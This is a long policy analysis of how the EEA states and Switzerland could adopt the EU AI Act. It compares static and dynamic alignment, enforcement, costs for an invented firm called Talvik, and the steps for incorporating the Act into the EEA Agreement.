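# Adopting the EU's AI rules from outside the EU: the EEA and Swiss arrangements as models

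## What is being adopted, and the two arrangements for adopting it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU passed it in 2024, and it binds all 27 member states. Four countries outside the EU that trade closely with it already adopt large parts of EU law by treaty. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein do so through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (the EEA Agreement), which extends the EU's single market to them. Switzerland does so more selectively, through a series of bilateral treaties. None of the four can vote on EU laws.

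The rules on labelling AI-made content show the difficulty this creates. Since 2 August 2026, anyone in the EU who publishes a deepfake (an image, recording or video made or altered by AI to resemble a real person, place or event) in the course of their work must label it, and chatbot users must be told that they are not talking to a person. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. The rules do not yet apply in Norway. Norway has no AI law of its own, as Estep reported in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), and Norwegian companies have to follow the EU rules only for AI systems meant for use in the EU.

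Norway is still waiting for the labelling rule and has not rejected it. Karianne Tung, the digitalisation minister at the time, told the news agency NTB that data protection, criminal and copyright law still cover AI in the meantime. Her government wanted the same rules as the EU and hoped to put a bill to parliament in spring 2027.

### What the AI Act covers

Most of the act's duties fall on providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market. Some fall on deployers, who use a system in their work. How much either must do depends on the risk of the use, and most AI systems, such as spell checkers, carry no specific duties.

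A few uses are illegal. The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, some of which have exceptions:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
- reading emotions in workplaces and schools
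- sorting people by biometric data to infer protected characteristics
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places
- generating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent

The AI omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added the last of these bans when it amended the act, and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The other eight have applied in the EU since February 2025. Norway does not have these either. In October 2026, the ban on employers reading their staff's emotions had still to take effect there, as Funderud reported in *Nye KI-regler* (2026).

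High-risk systems are legal, but their providers carry the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and show before sale that the system meets the requirements. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit, or policing. It can also be high-risk because it works as a safety component in a product that already needs an outside safety check under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices or lifts. The omnibus narrowed this second route. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a feature that only assists the user or improves performance no longer counts automatically, provided that its failure endangers nobody.

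The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to some products, including cars, aircraft and (since the omnibus) machinery. The EU will write equivalent requirements into the laws on those products. A country that adopted only the AI Act would therefore have no high-risk rules for AI in machinery. To match the EU, it would also need to adopt the machinery regulation and whatever the EU adds to it.

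The transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must design chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. Deployers must also tell people when using emotion recognition on them or sorting them by biometric data.

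The last set of duties concerns general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These duties apply to the model itself, whatever it is used for. Its provider must document it, give technical information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, its provider must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

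### Who enforces it

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check product safety in each member state, enforce the bans, the transparency duties and most of the high-risk rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces them when the EU's own institutions use AI. Only the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

The omnibus expanded the AI Office's powers, giving it sole charge of AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It also has sole charge of AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates separately. For example, the AI Office supervises a chatbot that a company runs on its own model, while a national authority supervises a recruiting tool that an unrelated start-up builds on the same model. National authorities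 keep control of some systems even if one company made both model and system, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

The AI Office's officials may enter the business premises of companies that provide these systems, copy and seal records, and fine companies. If an inspection needs a national judge's approval, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the office's decision. The right of entry covers premises "located in the Union", so it is unclear who would inspect a company in Reykjavik or Oslo.

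The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Three other bodies advise them: the AI Board (made up of the member states), a Scientific Panel of independent experts, and an Advisory Forum for business and civil society. The forum held its second meeting on 16 November, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

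### The dates now in force

The act applies in stages. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, most of which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and adds two transitional deadlines from the act.

| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
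| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy, and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; member states must have named their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; machine-readable marks from generators already on the market before August 2026 |
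| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have an AI regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment); general-purpose models from before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

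Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. A hiring tool sold in November 2027, for example, may remain exempt permanently if its design never changes significantly.

### The kinds of rule it produces

A government that says it will "adopt the AI Act" usually means the regulation, but that is only the top layer of the EU's AI rules. The European Parliament and the Council, made up of the member states' ministers, pass regulations together, and these apply in every member state without national laws to carry them out. The AI Act and the omnibus are both regulations. The omnibus is marked "Text with EEA relevance" under its title, which usually means that the EU expects Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to adopt it too.

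Under the AI Act, the Commission makes binding rules of two kinds. One kind, the delegated act, supplements the regulation or changes its less essential parts. It takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. Since the omnibus, fourteen provisions of the AI Act let the Commission adopt delegated acts. A new one allows it to limit the AI Act's requirements for products whose own safety law already protects people equally well. Another allows it to add uses to the high-risk list, so a country copying the EU could see a whole industry become high-risk without any new regulation.

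An implementing act sets uniform rules for how authorities apply the regulation. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU acts relevant to Norway, describes one on how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models. Under this act, outside experts who take part must stay independent throughout their appointment, declare their interests and keep trade secrets confidential. The company that made the model may submit reasoned comments on the experts.

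The other three kinds do not bind companies in the same way, though they have considerable influence in practice. Guidelines explain how the Commission reads the law. The Commission issued its guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before those duties began (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). They cover, for example, which ordinary editing, such as spelling correction, falls under an exception. A code of practice is a voluntary set of steps that companies can follow to show that they comply. The code on labelling AI-generated content dates from 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that companies may rely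 on it.

Harmonised standards are technical specifications from the European standards organisations. Once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, was still a draft, open for public comment until 30 July 2026.

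The standards are arriving after the act, and this has already caused trouble inside the EU. The act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk, and engineers would use the standard to learn how. In the omnibus, the EU attributed the heavier-than-expected burden of compliance to the late standards and to slow preparations in the member states. A country outside the EU that copied only the binding texts would impose the duty on its companies without giving them the most practical way to meet it.

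### The EEA Agreement

The EEA Agreement joins the 27 EU states with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are all the members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) except Switzerland. The EU's predecessor and the EFTA states of the time signed it in 1992, and it has been in force since 1994. It extends to the three states the free movement of goods, services, capital and people, along with EU competition law and much of the law on matters such as consumer protection and the environment. It excludes the customs union, taxation, the euro, and the common policies on agriculture, fisheries and foreign trade. The three states and the EU add new EU acts to the agreement by consensus in the EEA Joint Committee, which usually meets eight times a year. On 5 June 2026 the committee added 55 acts, most of them on food and animal feed, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs'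 *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (2026). After that meeting, 556 acts that already applied in the EU were still waiting to be added, and the ministry expects there will always be some backlog. The AI Act has not yet been added. The EFTA Surveillance Authority and the EFTA Court do for the three states much of what the Commission and the Court of Justice do inside the EU.

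### The Swiss bilateral treaties

Switzerland helped negotiate and signed the EEA Agreement, but Swiss voters rejected it on 6 December 1992, with 50.3% against. The government then sought access to the single market one subject at a time. Seven agreements followed in 1999, on the free movement of people, technical barriers to trade, public procurement, agriculture, road and rail transport, aviation and research. A second set in 2004 included Swiss participation in the Schengen area of passport-free travel. The agreement on technical barriers is a mutual recognition agreement, under which each side accepts product tests and certificates from the other. It is the most relevant to AI, since more and more products contain AI. Most trade in services, including finance, lies outside the treaties, and none of them covers the regulation of AI as such. Switzerland has no counterpart to the EFTA Surveillance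 Authority. Joint committees of the two sides manage the agreements, usually one per agreement.

### Static and dynamic alignment

The two arrangements differ mainly in how they handle later changes to the law. Under static alignment, a country copies the other side's law as it stood on one date, and any later change needs a new decision. Under dynamic alignment, the country must keep updating its law as the other side's law changes. The EEA Agreement is dynamic. Most of the Swiss agreements of 1999 are static, and both sides must approve updates. Switzerland's Schengen agreement is dynamic, and it lapses if Switzerland refuses a new Schengen rule and the two sides find no other solution.

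A country that copies the AI Act without updating the copy can quickly diverge from EU law without deciding to. Suppose a country had copied the act word for word on 1 August 2024, the day it entered into force. By December 2026, its hiring-software companies would have been under the full high-risk rules for four months, while their EU competitors had another year to prepare. It would also lack a ban on apps that generate fake nude pictures of real people, which the EU has banned since 2 December 2026.

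Dynamic alignment avoids this, but it commits the country to changes that it cannot foresee or vote on. These changes can come quickly. The omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to law, and it amended the AI Act before the act had entered the EEA Agreement. As Teige noted in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (2026), Norway opened a consultation on the amendments on 30 October while still preparing its first AI law. The technology is changing too. When the AI Office reviewed recent developments for the Advisory Forum in November, it included AI systems that automate AI research, an unexpected topic for a law built on product safety.

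Can a country that had no vote on these rules adopt them on workable terms, even when the rules and the technology change this quickly? Workable terms must meet three conditions. The country's companies should face the same rules at home as in the EU, at about the same time. Somebody must have the authority to enforce the rules on the country's territory, including against the makers of the largest models. The country also needs a way to influence the rules it will later have to adopt, or at least a tolerable way to refuse them.

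## What a government gains by adopting rules its exporters must already follow

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which reproduces the text as amended in 2026. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. This covers companies that sell no software there, such as a recruitment agency in another country that ranks applicants with an AI tool and sends the shortlist to an employer in Munich.

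Talvik, an invented company, has 30 employees in a country outside the EU. Its software ranks job applicants, and a built-in chatbot asks them opening questions. Talvik sells it to employers at home and in Denmark and Germany. Since August 2026 the chatbot has had to tell applicants in those two countries that they are talking to a machine. From 2 December 2027 the ranking tool will count as high-risk there, and Talvik will need risk management, logs and technical documentation, among other things. Talvik cannot rely for long on the exemption for systems already on the market, because software companies rarely go years without changing a product's design.

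Talvik has these duties whatever its own government does, so the case for national adoption has to rest on something else.

### What a copied statute can deliver

The people who live in the country gain the most, and the government can secure this gain without an agreement with anyone. Article 2 of the AI Act covers affected people only if they are in the EU. When an employer in Talvik's own country ranks local applicants with Talvik's software, the Act does not protect those applicants. They may still benefit, because Talvik will probably sell one version everywhere instead of maintaining two. A competitor that sells only at home has no such reason to follow the Act, and the home authorities cannot enforce it against either company. A national statute with the same text would protect the applicants and give the authorities rules to enforce. There is some demand for such rules. About 70%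 of Norwegians wanted strict AI rules in a survey by the engineering firm Ramboll, reported in Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus*.

It is less certain how much protection the text gives. In *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025), its response to the government's consultation, Norway's equality ombud (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet) welcomed the text as a great step forward but found several gaps. Providers judge for themselves whether their system is biased, and they can usually sell it without approval from an outside body. The ombud borrowed an example from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, about software that detects skin cancer better on light skin than on dark. Its maker can state that the software is meant for light skin, or declare lower accuracy for dark skin. The product then works as documented, but patients with dark skin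 get worse care.

Most private employers are also exempt from one of the act's safeguards, an assessment of how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. Public bodies must make this assessment before using such a system, but private companies must do so only if they provide public services or use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most of Talvik's customers would not have to make one.

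The omnibus has since fixed one of the problems the ombud listed. The 2024 text let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but did not let the employers and agencies that deploy the systems do the same. The omnibus extends that permission to deployers and to other kinds of AI, though still only where strictly necessary. A country can also go further than the EU, since Article 2 of the act lets member states keep or introduce rules that are more favourable to workers.

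A country can also get a single rulebook for home and export sales by passing its own statute. TEK Norge, an association of computing firms, argued in its *Høringssvar* that any departure from the AI Act would create special Norwegian rules, raise the cost of compliance and put off investors. It wanted the same text on the same timetable. A statute can copy the text, but parliament has to amend it whenever the EU amends the act. The country's regulators and courts may also interpret the same words differently, since nothing obliges them to follow the EU's Court of Justice.

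The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative inside the EU. If a small country copied the Act and only replaced "the Union" with its own name, every EU company selling such a system there would need a representative in that country, and some would stop selling there. The government can avoid this by treating EU providers and EU certificates as domestic. It can do this without the EU's agreement, but it cannot make the EU treat the country's own providers and certificates the same way.

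### What takes a treaty

The lack of a treaty will affect Talvik most directly by requiring its providers of high-risk AI systems to appoint a representative in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 22*, a provider established outside the EU must give a written mandate to someone established inside it before selling a high-risk system there. The representative checks that the provider has carried out its conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the requirements) and drawn up the paperwork. It keeps the documents available to the authorities for ten years, gives them information and logs on request, and cooperates with investigations. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the authorities why. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, the purpose is to ensure that authorities can always get the information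 they need from someone in the EU.

Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* requires companies that make such models to appoint a representative too. If a provider doesn't appoint one, authorities can restrict or ban the product and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Friedl, 2025). They can also fine representatives, which presumably affects what representatives charge.

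The duty to appoint an EU representative depends on where the provider is established, so a country can't remove it by copying the act exactly into its own law. The burden is uneven because a representative can be any person or company in the EU that accepts the mandate. A large exporter can appoint its own subsidiary in Frankfurt, but Talvik, with 30 people and one office, would have to hire a representative.

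Some AI needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to test products, before it can go on sale. The European Commission's *Article 39* allows testing bodies in a non-EU country to do this work only if the country has an agreement with the EU and the bodies meet the act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Without an agreement, a laboratory's certificates would not count, however good the laboratory was. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* links this rule to the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization, which favour the mutual recognition of test results.

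Formal cooperation between supervisors also requires a treaty. Under the act, providers report serious incidents to national authorities, which pass the reports on to the Commission, and national authorities meet in the AI Board. A country that has only copied the act's text receives reports only about its own market. If Talvik's software starts rejecting every applicant over 50 in Denmark, the Danish authority has no duty to tell the authority in Talvik's home country, which may be supervising the same software.

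Næringslivets Sikkerhetsråd, a security council owned by Norwegian business associations, supported making the communications authority Nkom the contact point with the EU. Norwegian law can give Nkom that role but cannot oblige EU bodies to deal with it. The council also wanted Norwegian companies to have a say in writing guidelines and standards.

### One company at four levels of alignment

A government can leave compliance to its exporters, unilaterally copy the EU's rules into its own law, agree with the EU on recognition for AI in products, or adopt the whole act by treaty. The table shows what each choice would mean for Talvik once the high-risk rules for hiring apply in the EU.

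| Level of alignment | Talvik's sales at home | Talvik's sales in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to exporters | No AI-specific duties | All the act's duties, and a representative in the EU |
| Copy the text unilaterally | The same duties as in the EU, until the EU changes them | All the act's duties, and a representative in the EU |
| Agree recognition for AI in products | No AI-specific duties, unless the country also copies the hiring rules | All the act's duties, and a representative in the EU |
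| Take over the whole act by treaty | The same duties as in the EU, with updates | All the act's duties, no representative |

If the government leaves exporters to follow the EU's rules on their own, Talvik is at a disadvantage in its home market, because it pays to meet those rules while a local rival that never exports sells a cheaper product to the same employers. Norway is roughly in this position now, though it intends to adopt the rules.

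Copying the EU rules removes that disadvantage, because the local rival has to meet the same standard. Talvik also gains a regulator it can call for advice in its own language, though its costs in the EU stay the same.

Recognition for AI in products does not help Talvik, because providers of recruitment software generally assess their own systems and have no outside certificate to recognise. It helps companies whose products already need outside approval, such as makers of medical devices or lifts with AI in a safety function. They could have both the product and its AI tested at home and then sell across the EU. Switzerland's agreement with the EU on technical barriers is of this kind. A government whose AI companies mostly sell software can expect little from such an agreement.

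Taking over the whole act by treaty lets Talvik drop the representative. When an EU act enters the EEA Agreement, its references to EU territory also cover Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, so a provider in Oslo is no longer in a third country. But the government can't leave out the parts it dislikes, as it could if it copied the act. In the memo on europalov.no's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, Norway's digitalisation ministry wrote that the country must take over the regulation as it stands, with only the changes in the Joint Committee's adaptation text.

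If a country has already copied the EU's rules accurately into its own law, a treaty with the EU saves a software exporter only the cost of one representative and some worry about the rules diverging. That is a modest benefit for years of negotiation. A treaty matters more for products that need certificates, for cooperation between supervisors, and because it obliges the country to keep its rules up to date, which a busy parliament will otherwise neglect.

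### What adoption costs, and who pays

The ministry's memo, last updated in December 2024, predicts spending on supervision and investment by companies but gives no figure for either. In *Utkast til ny lov om kunstig intelligens (KI-loven)*, Norway's trade ministry, Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet, had no comments on the draft AI law but asked for a thorough study of the effects on business. In a survey published by the App Association, a lobby group for small technology firms, companies in the UK and the EU complained that regulation takes up their money and time and loses them customers. Computer Weekly reported this as a claim about regulation in general, so it is a poor guide to what the AI Act would cost a Norwegian company.

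Exporters like Talvik already pay to comply with the act, so national adoption would add little to their costs. The new costs would fall on companies that sell only at home, on organisations that use high-risk systems there, and on the state.

The rules do burden small companies that sell only at home. TEK Norge pointed out that quality management, technical documentation and logging cost much the same whatever a company's size, and that Norwegian companies have a small home market over which to spread those costs. It also expected cautious companies to do unnecessary work, because wrongly treating a system as high-risk wastes some money, while wrongly treating it as harmless risks a fine of up to €15 million. TEK Norge saw something similar with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, when uncertainty led Norwegian organisations to postpone or drop digital projects.

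The EU has addressed some of these complaints. TEK Norge objected that most of the relief for small businesses stopped at ten employees, which would leave out a company like Talvik. According to Cooley, the omnibus extends simpler documentation to companies somewhat above the EU's size limit for medium-sized ones. TEK Norge also asked for wide use of Article 6(3), which exempts systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, such as those that only tidy up a document's language.

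The equality ombud considers that provision the act's greatest weakness because providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. For hiring software, that worry seems overstated. A listed system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically assesses their personal characteristics, is always high-risk, and it is hard to rank applicants without profiling them. Providers that claim the exemption must still register in an EU database, a duty the EU considered abolishing in the omnibus but kept. An authority with enough staff can therefore see who has claimed the exemption and check whether they qualify.

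Companies may still move away. Computer Weekly described a Norwegian industry already losing firms. Gelato, a start-up worth $1 billion, said it was moving to Sweden. The robotics firm 1X went to Silicon Valley, Cognite announced a move to the US, and the construction AI company Consigli moved to the UK. Ingvild Strand von Krogh of the business association Abelia said that several early-stage companies were looking at the UK because it has no AI Act and offers better access to capital.

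These cases are weak evidence against the AI Act. Gelato and 1X blamed Norwegian taxes, and Sweden, as an EU member, applies the act directly. Cognite's case is closer to the worry, because the company wanted faster growth than it expected in Europe's regulated market, but it was not leaving because of one particular law. A person with close ties to the industry, quoted anonymously in Computer Weekly, called Norway's wealth and exit taxes "monumentally stupid" and described founders owing tax on shares they had not sold.

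A company also gains less by moving than it might seem to. A recruitment software company that leaves Oslo for London keeps every duty on its EU sales. It will also need a representative in the EU, a requirement that Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* describes for UK providers. Abelia and TEK Norge both supported adopting the act despite their worries. Bram Timmermans, who leads the innovation school at the Norwegian School of Economics, expected it to make little difference, since most Norwegian AI companies build tools for industries such as oil, fish and shipping. Some of these tools, such as software that counts salmon, are not on the act's high-risk list.

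Moving does help a company that has no EU customers yet, because it can build its product in a country without the rules and comply later, when it has the money. The same unnamed person argued that Norway could have given its own companies this extra time by adopting the rules slowly. New rules take time to enter the EEA Agreement, and Norway might have delayed them by up to two years. Instead the government planned to apply them in August 2026, as soon as they applied in the EU.

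The Norwegian ministry wanted to move fast to avoid a gap between Norwegian and EU rules. Norway missed its date, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules for hiring by sixteen months. If Norway had met its original timetable without following the postponement, its hiring rules would have taken effect before the EU's, creating the kind of gap the ministry wanted to avoid.

Because the AI Act is not yet part of the EEA Agreement, Norway has gone without its bans and its duty to label deepfakes, which require little of an ordinary company. The high-risk rules have not started in the EU either. Waiting also helps start-ups less than promised. A hiring tool needs suitable training data, automatic logs and a way for a person to overrule it, and these are much easier to design in at the start than to add once 200 employers are using the product. A government persuaded by the argument for waiting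 could still pass the bans and transparency duties as national law at once and bring in the high-risk rules on the day they start in the EU. Norway could do this too until the act enters the EEA Agreement.

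## Taking an EU act into the EEA Agreement, step by step

In March 2025 the Norwegian government expected to apply the AI Act at the same time as the EU. Karianne Tung, then digitalisation minister, said in the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025) that Norway was "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU". Her ministry planned to have a Norwegian law in force by late summer 2026. According to its memo updated on 12 November 2026, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), the AI Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement and the Norwegian law had no firm date.

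An EU act passes through six steps before it binds anyone in Oslo, Reykjavik or Vaduz:

1. Experts from the three EEA EFTA states decide whether the act concerns a subject that the agreement covers.
2. The EFTA side drafts a decision for the EEA Joint Committee, with any changes that the act needs.
3. The EU side settles its own position on the draft.
4. The Joint Committee adopts the decision by consensus.
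5. Any state whose constitution requires it asks its parliament for approval.
6. Each state gives the act force in its own law.

The AI Act has passed the first step. In August 2026 Norway was still negotiating with the EU over the changes the act needs, but had already drafted the national law for the last step.

### Does the act belong in the agreement?

The EEA Agreement does not define "EEA relevance". Article 102 applies when the EU legislates on an issue "governed by this Agreement", so officials check whether the agreement covers the new act's subject. It covers lift safety, for example, but not fishing quotas. The words "Text with EEA relevance" under an act's title reflect only the EU's opinion, and the EFTA side makes its own assessment.

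That assessment excludes many EU acts. According to the EEA Joint Committee's *State of Decision Making in the EEA January* (2025), the EFTA side identified 495 acts in 2024 in the field covered by the Joint Committee's subcommittee on the free movement of goods, excluded 116 and sent 378 on to the EU.

The Commission did not mark its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act as EEA-relevant. The Council added the mark to its own version on 6 December 2022. A Norwegian government working group also concluded in autumn 2023 that the act was EEA-relevant, according to the ministry's earlier memo on europalov.no. The European Union kept the mark when it adopted the act in June 2024.

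The act's legal basis had suggested from the beginning that it was relevant to the EEA. The EU adopted it under two treaty articles, one on data protection and the other on harmonising national laws for the single market, which is the core of the EEA Agreement. Norway sent the Commission its position during the public consultation of 2021, but did not settle whether the act was relevant until two and a half years after the proposal, when the EU was about to agree on the final text. For the omnibus, the EU side took a position at once, and the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) is marked as relevant to the EEA on its first page.

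Norway's foreign minister expects this step to become harder. In the government's work programme, *Arbeidsprogrammet for EU- og EØS-saker 2026* (2026), he wrote that the EU now proposes large packages in which some acts clearly concern the EEA, some clearly do not, and many fall in between. Several ministries then have to agree. The AI Act raises the same problem within a single regulation, since it covers both AI in lifts and facial recognition by the police.

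### A regulation comes in as it stands

Under Article 7 of the EEA Agreement, each state chooses how to write the result a directive requires into its own law, but a regulation must become part of national law "as such". (The ministry's memo cites letter b of the article for the rule on regulations, but that letter covers directives. The rule is in letter a.) The AI Act is a regulation, so a government cannot summarise it, reorder it or leave out an article that a national statute already covers.

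Norway's draft AI law is therefore short. It gives the regulation the force of Norwegian law and adds what the EU leaves to each state, such as naming the supervisory authorities and setting up a system of fines. Norway used the same method for the GDPR in 2018. The national human rights institution, NIM, thought it had worked well and supported it again in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025).

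The method makes the law harder to read. Norwegian statutes are usually brief and plain, but readers of this one must consult 113 articles in the EU's drafting style. NIM thought this was a good reason not to make breaches a crime, as the ministry had also concluded. People must be able to foresee what they can be punished for, and few could work that out from a complex regulation that the courts have hardly interpreted. The draft instead relies on administrative fines, which can also be imposed on public authorities, and on penalties that accumulate until the offender complies.

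The draft also lets the government fill in details later by ministerial regulation. The welfare agency Nav welcomed this in *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), because the authorities can then make the rules more specific as they gain experience.

It is less clear how far a state may add its own rules. The ministry saw little room for national variation. Arnesen, Baste, Esayas and colleagues (2025), six current and former law researchers at the University of Oslo, agreed that the AI Act in principle harmonises the field completely. But they argued that a state may still limit the use of AI in particular sectors or give more rights to the people affected. They pointed to Italy, which has passed supplementary rules, and asked the ministry to say where Norway could do the same. A government that takes over the act should answer this before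 its parliament debates the bill. Otherwise, members who propose rules on AI in schools or hospitals will be told that EU law might forbid those rules.

### Police and borders

The EEA Agreement does not cover police and criminal justice cooperation, border and passport control, or foreign and security policy. Parts of the AI Act do. In its consultation paper, the Norwegian ministry listed the provisions that it considered outside the agreement so far as they concern law enforcement:

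- the ban on predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- the ban on sorting people by biometric data to infer protected characteristics
- the restrictions on live facial recognition in public places
- the rule that police need authorisation to identify a suspect from recordings afterwards by facial recognition or similar means

Only law enforcement use falls outside the EEA Agreement. A shopping centre that sorted its visitors by inferred ethnicity would break a ban that enters the EEA with the rest of the act, but the Agreement would not apply that ban to the police. The ministry also planned to check whether some of the provisions on law enforcement might bind Norway as part of the Schengen rules.

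The ministry saw no need to copy the bans on police use. Norwegian police may use intrusive methods only if a statute clearly allows them, and no statute allows police to profile people as future criminals or to run live facial recognition in public.

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, disagreed. It recommended adopting the whole act, including the parts outside the EEA, and going further by banning remote biometric identification altogether, as MLex's *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025) reported. The authority argued that legal protection in Norway should be "not weaker than for other citizens in the EU", as translated in Biometric Update's *Norway’s data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification*. It also expected borderline cases in which the police might not know whether a tool was illegal, and wanted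 the statute to settle them.

The Oslo researchers thought that the ministry had drawn the line too quickly. "Law enforcement" has no clear boundary, and some administrative bodies, which might include a welfare office investigating benefit fraud, would probably say that they enforce the law. The researchers also wanted the ministry to examine whether leaving these provisions out would conflict with the principle that the same rules apply in the same way throughout the EEA. They agreed that current Norwegian law gives roughly the same protection as the act, but still wanted the bans written into legislation.

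Datatilsynet has the stronger argument. An EU government that wants live facial recognition has to stay within the act's exceptions, however large its majority. If the bans stay outside the EEA Agreement, a Norwegian majority could authorise more than any EU state may, limited only by the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The ministry is right that the police have no such powers today, but parliament could vote to grant them.

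The government has since moved towards the critics on one point. On 21 November 2025 it sent out a separate proposal on police use of AI to identify people from recordings afterwards, which takes the AI Act's level of protection as its starting point. KK-utvalget (2026), a committee that monitors covert police surveillance, welcomed the proposal.

The EEA Agreement does not apply to Svalbard, the Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, so Norway's draft law would let the government extend the AI Act to Svalbard and the continental shelf by regulation.

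### Drafting the decision

Joint Committee decisions are short because they refer to the EU act by number instead of reproducing it. A draft published by the Council of the EU (2025), on temporary rules for combating child sexual abuse online, is typical. It adds the EU regulations to the agreement, along with an adaptation text containing the changes that make the act work in the three states. This adaptation text requires the EFTA Surveillance Authority to pass information it receives from companies to the Commission without undue delay. The next article gives the Icelandic and Norwegian translations the same authority as the EU versions. Liechtenstein needs no translation because German is already an EU language. Article 3 sets the date of entry into force, provided any parliament that must approve the decision has done so.

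Many changes need no drafting because Protocol 1 to the EEA Agreement sets standing rules for reading every incorporated act, including one that extends references to EU territory to the three states.

The AI Act needs more than the standard changes. Under the act, data protection authorities supervise high-risk systems used in policing, border control and justice, and the ministry expected this to need adapting because those fields lie partly outside the EEA Agreement. It also listed the powers that the act gives only to the AI Office, which are harder to fit into the two-pillar structure. The act also refers to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is not part of the EEA Agreement. The ministry saw little problem with this, since the Charter largely matches the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all three states.

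The Commission can set the EU's position on its own when a decision extends an act with only technical changes. If the changes go further, the member states decide in the Council. The Commission sent the draft decision on the EU's crypto-assets regulation to the Council because the adaptations divided supervision between the EU's financial authorities and the EFTA Surveillance Authority. The AI Act will probably also go to the Council, for a similar reason. That would add a stage and give 27 governments a chance to question why companies in three non-member states should have a different supervisor.

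### Consensus, and how long it takes

In the Joint Committee, the EU takes a single position, and the three EFTA states must agree on a joint one. If Iceland objects to an act, Norway cannot go ahead without it unless the committee agrees on an exemption for Iceland. Most decisions pass without difficulty. The committee incorporated 624 acts in 2023 and 557 in 2024, according to the EEA Joint Committee (2025).

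Under Article 102, the committee is to decide as soon as possible after the EU adopts an act, so that the rules can apply across the EEA at the same time. The delay differed widely between two earlier digital regulations. The GDPR began to apply in the EU on 25 May 2018. The committee added it to the agreement on 6 July, and it took effect in the three states two weeks later. The Data Governance Act, a regulation on sharing and reusing data, has applied in the EU since September 2023, but the committee incorporated it only at the end of 2025, by Decision No 307/2025 (EEA Joint Committee, 2026).

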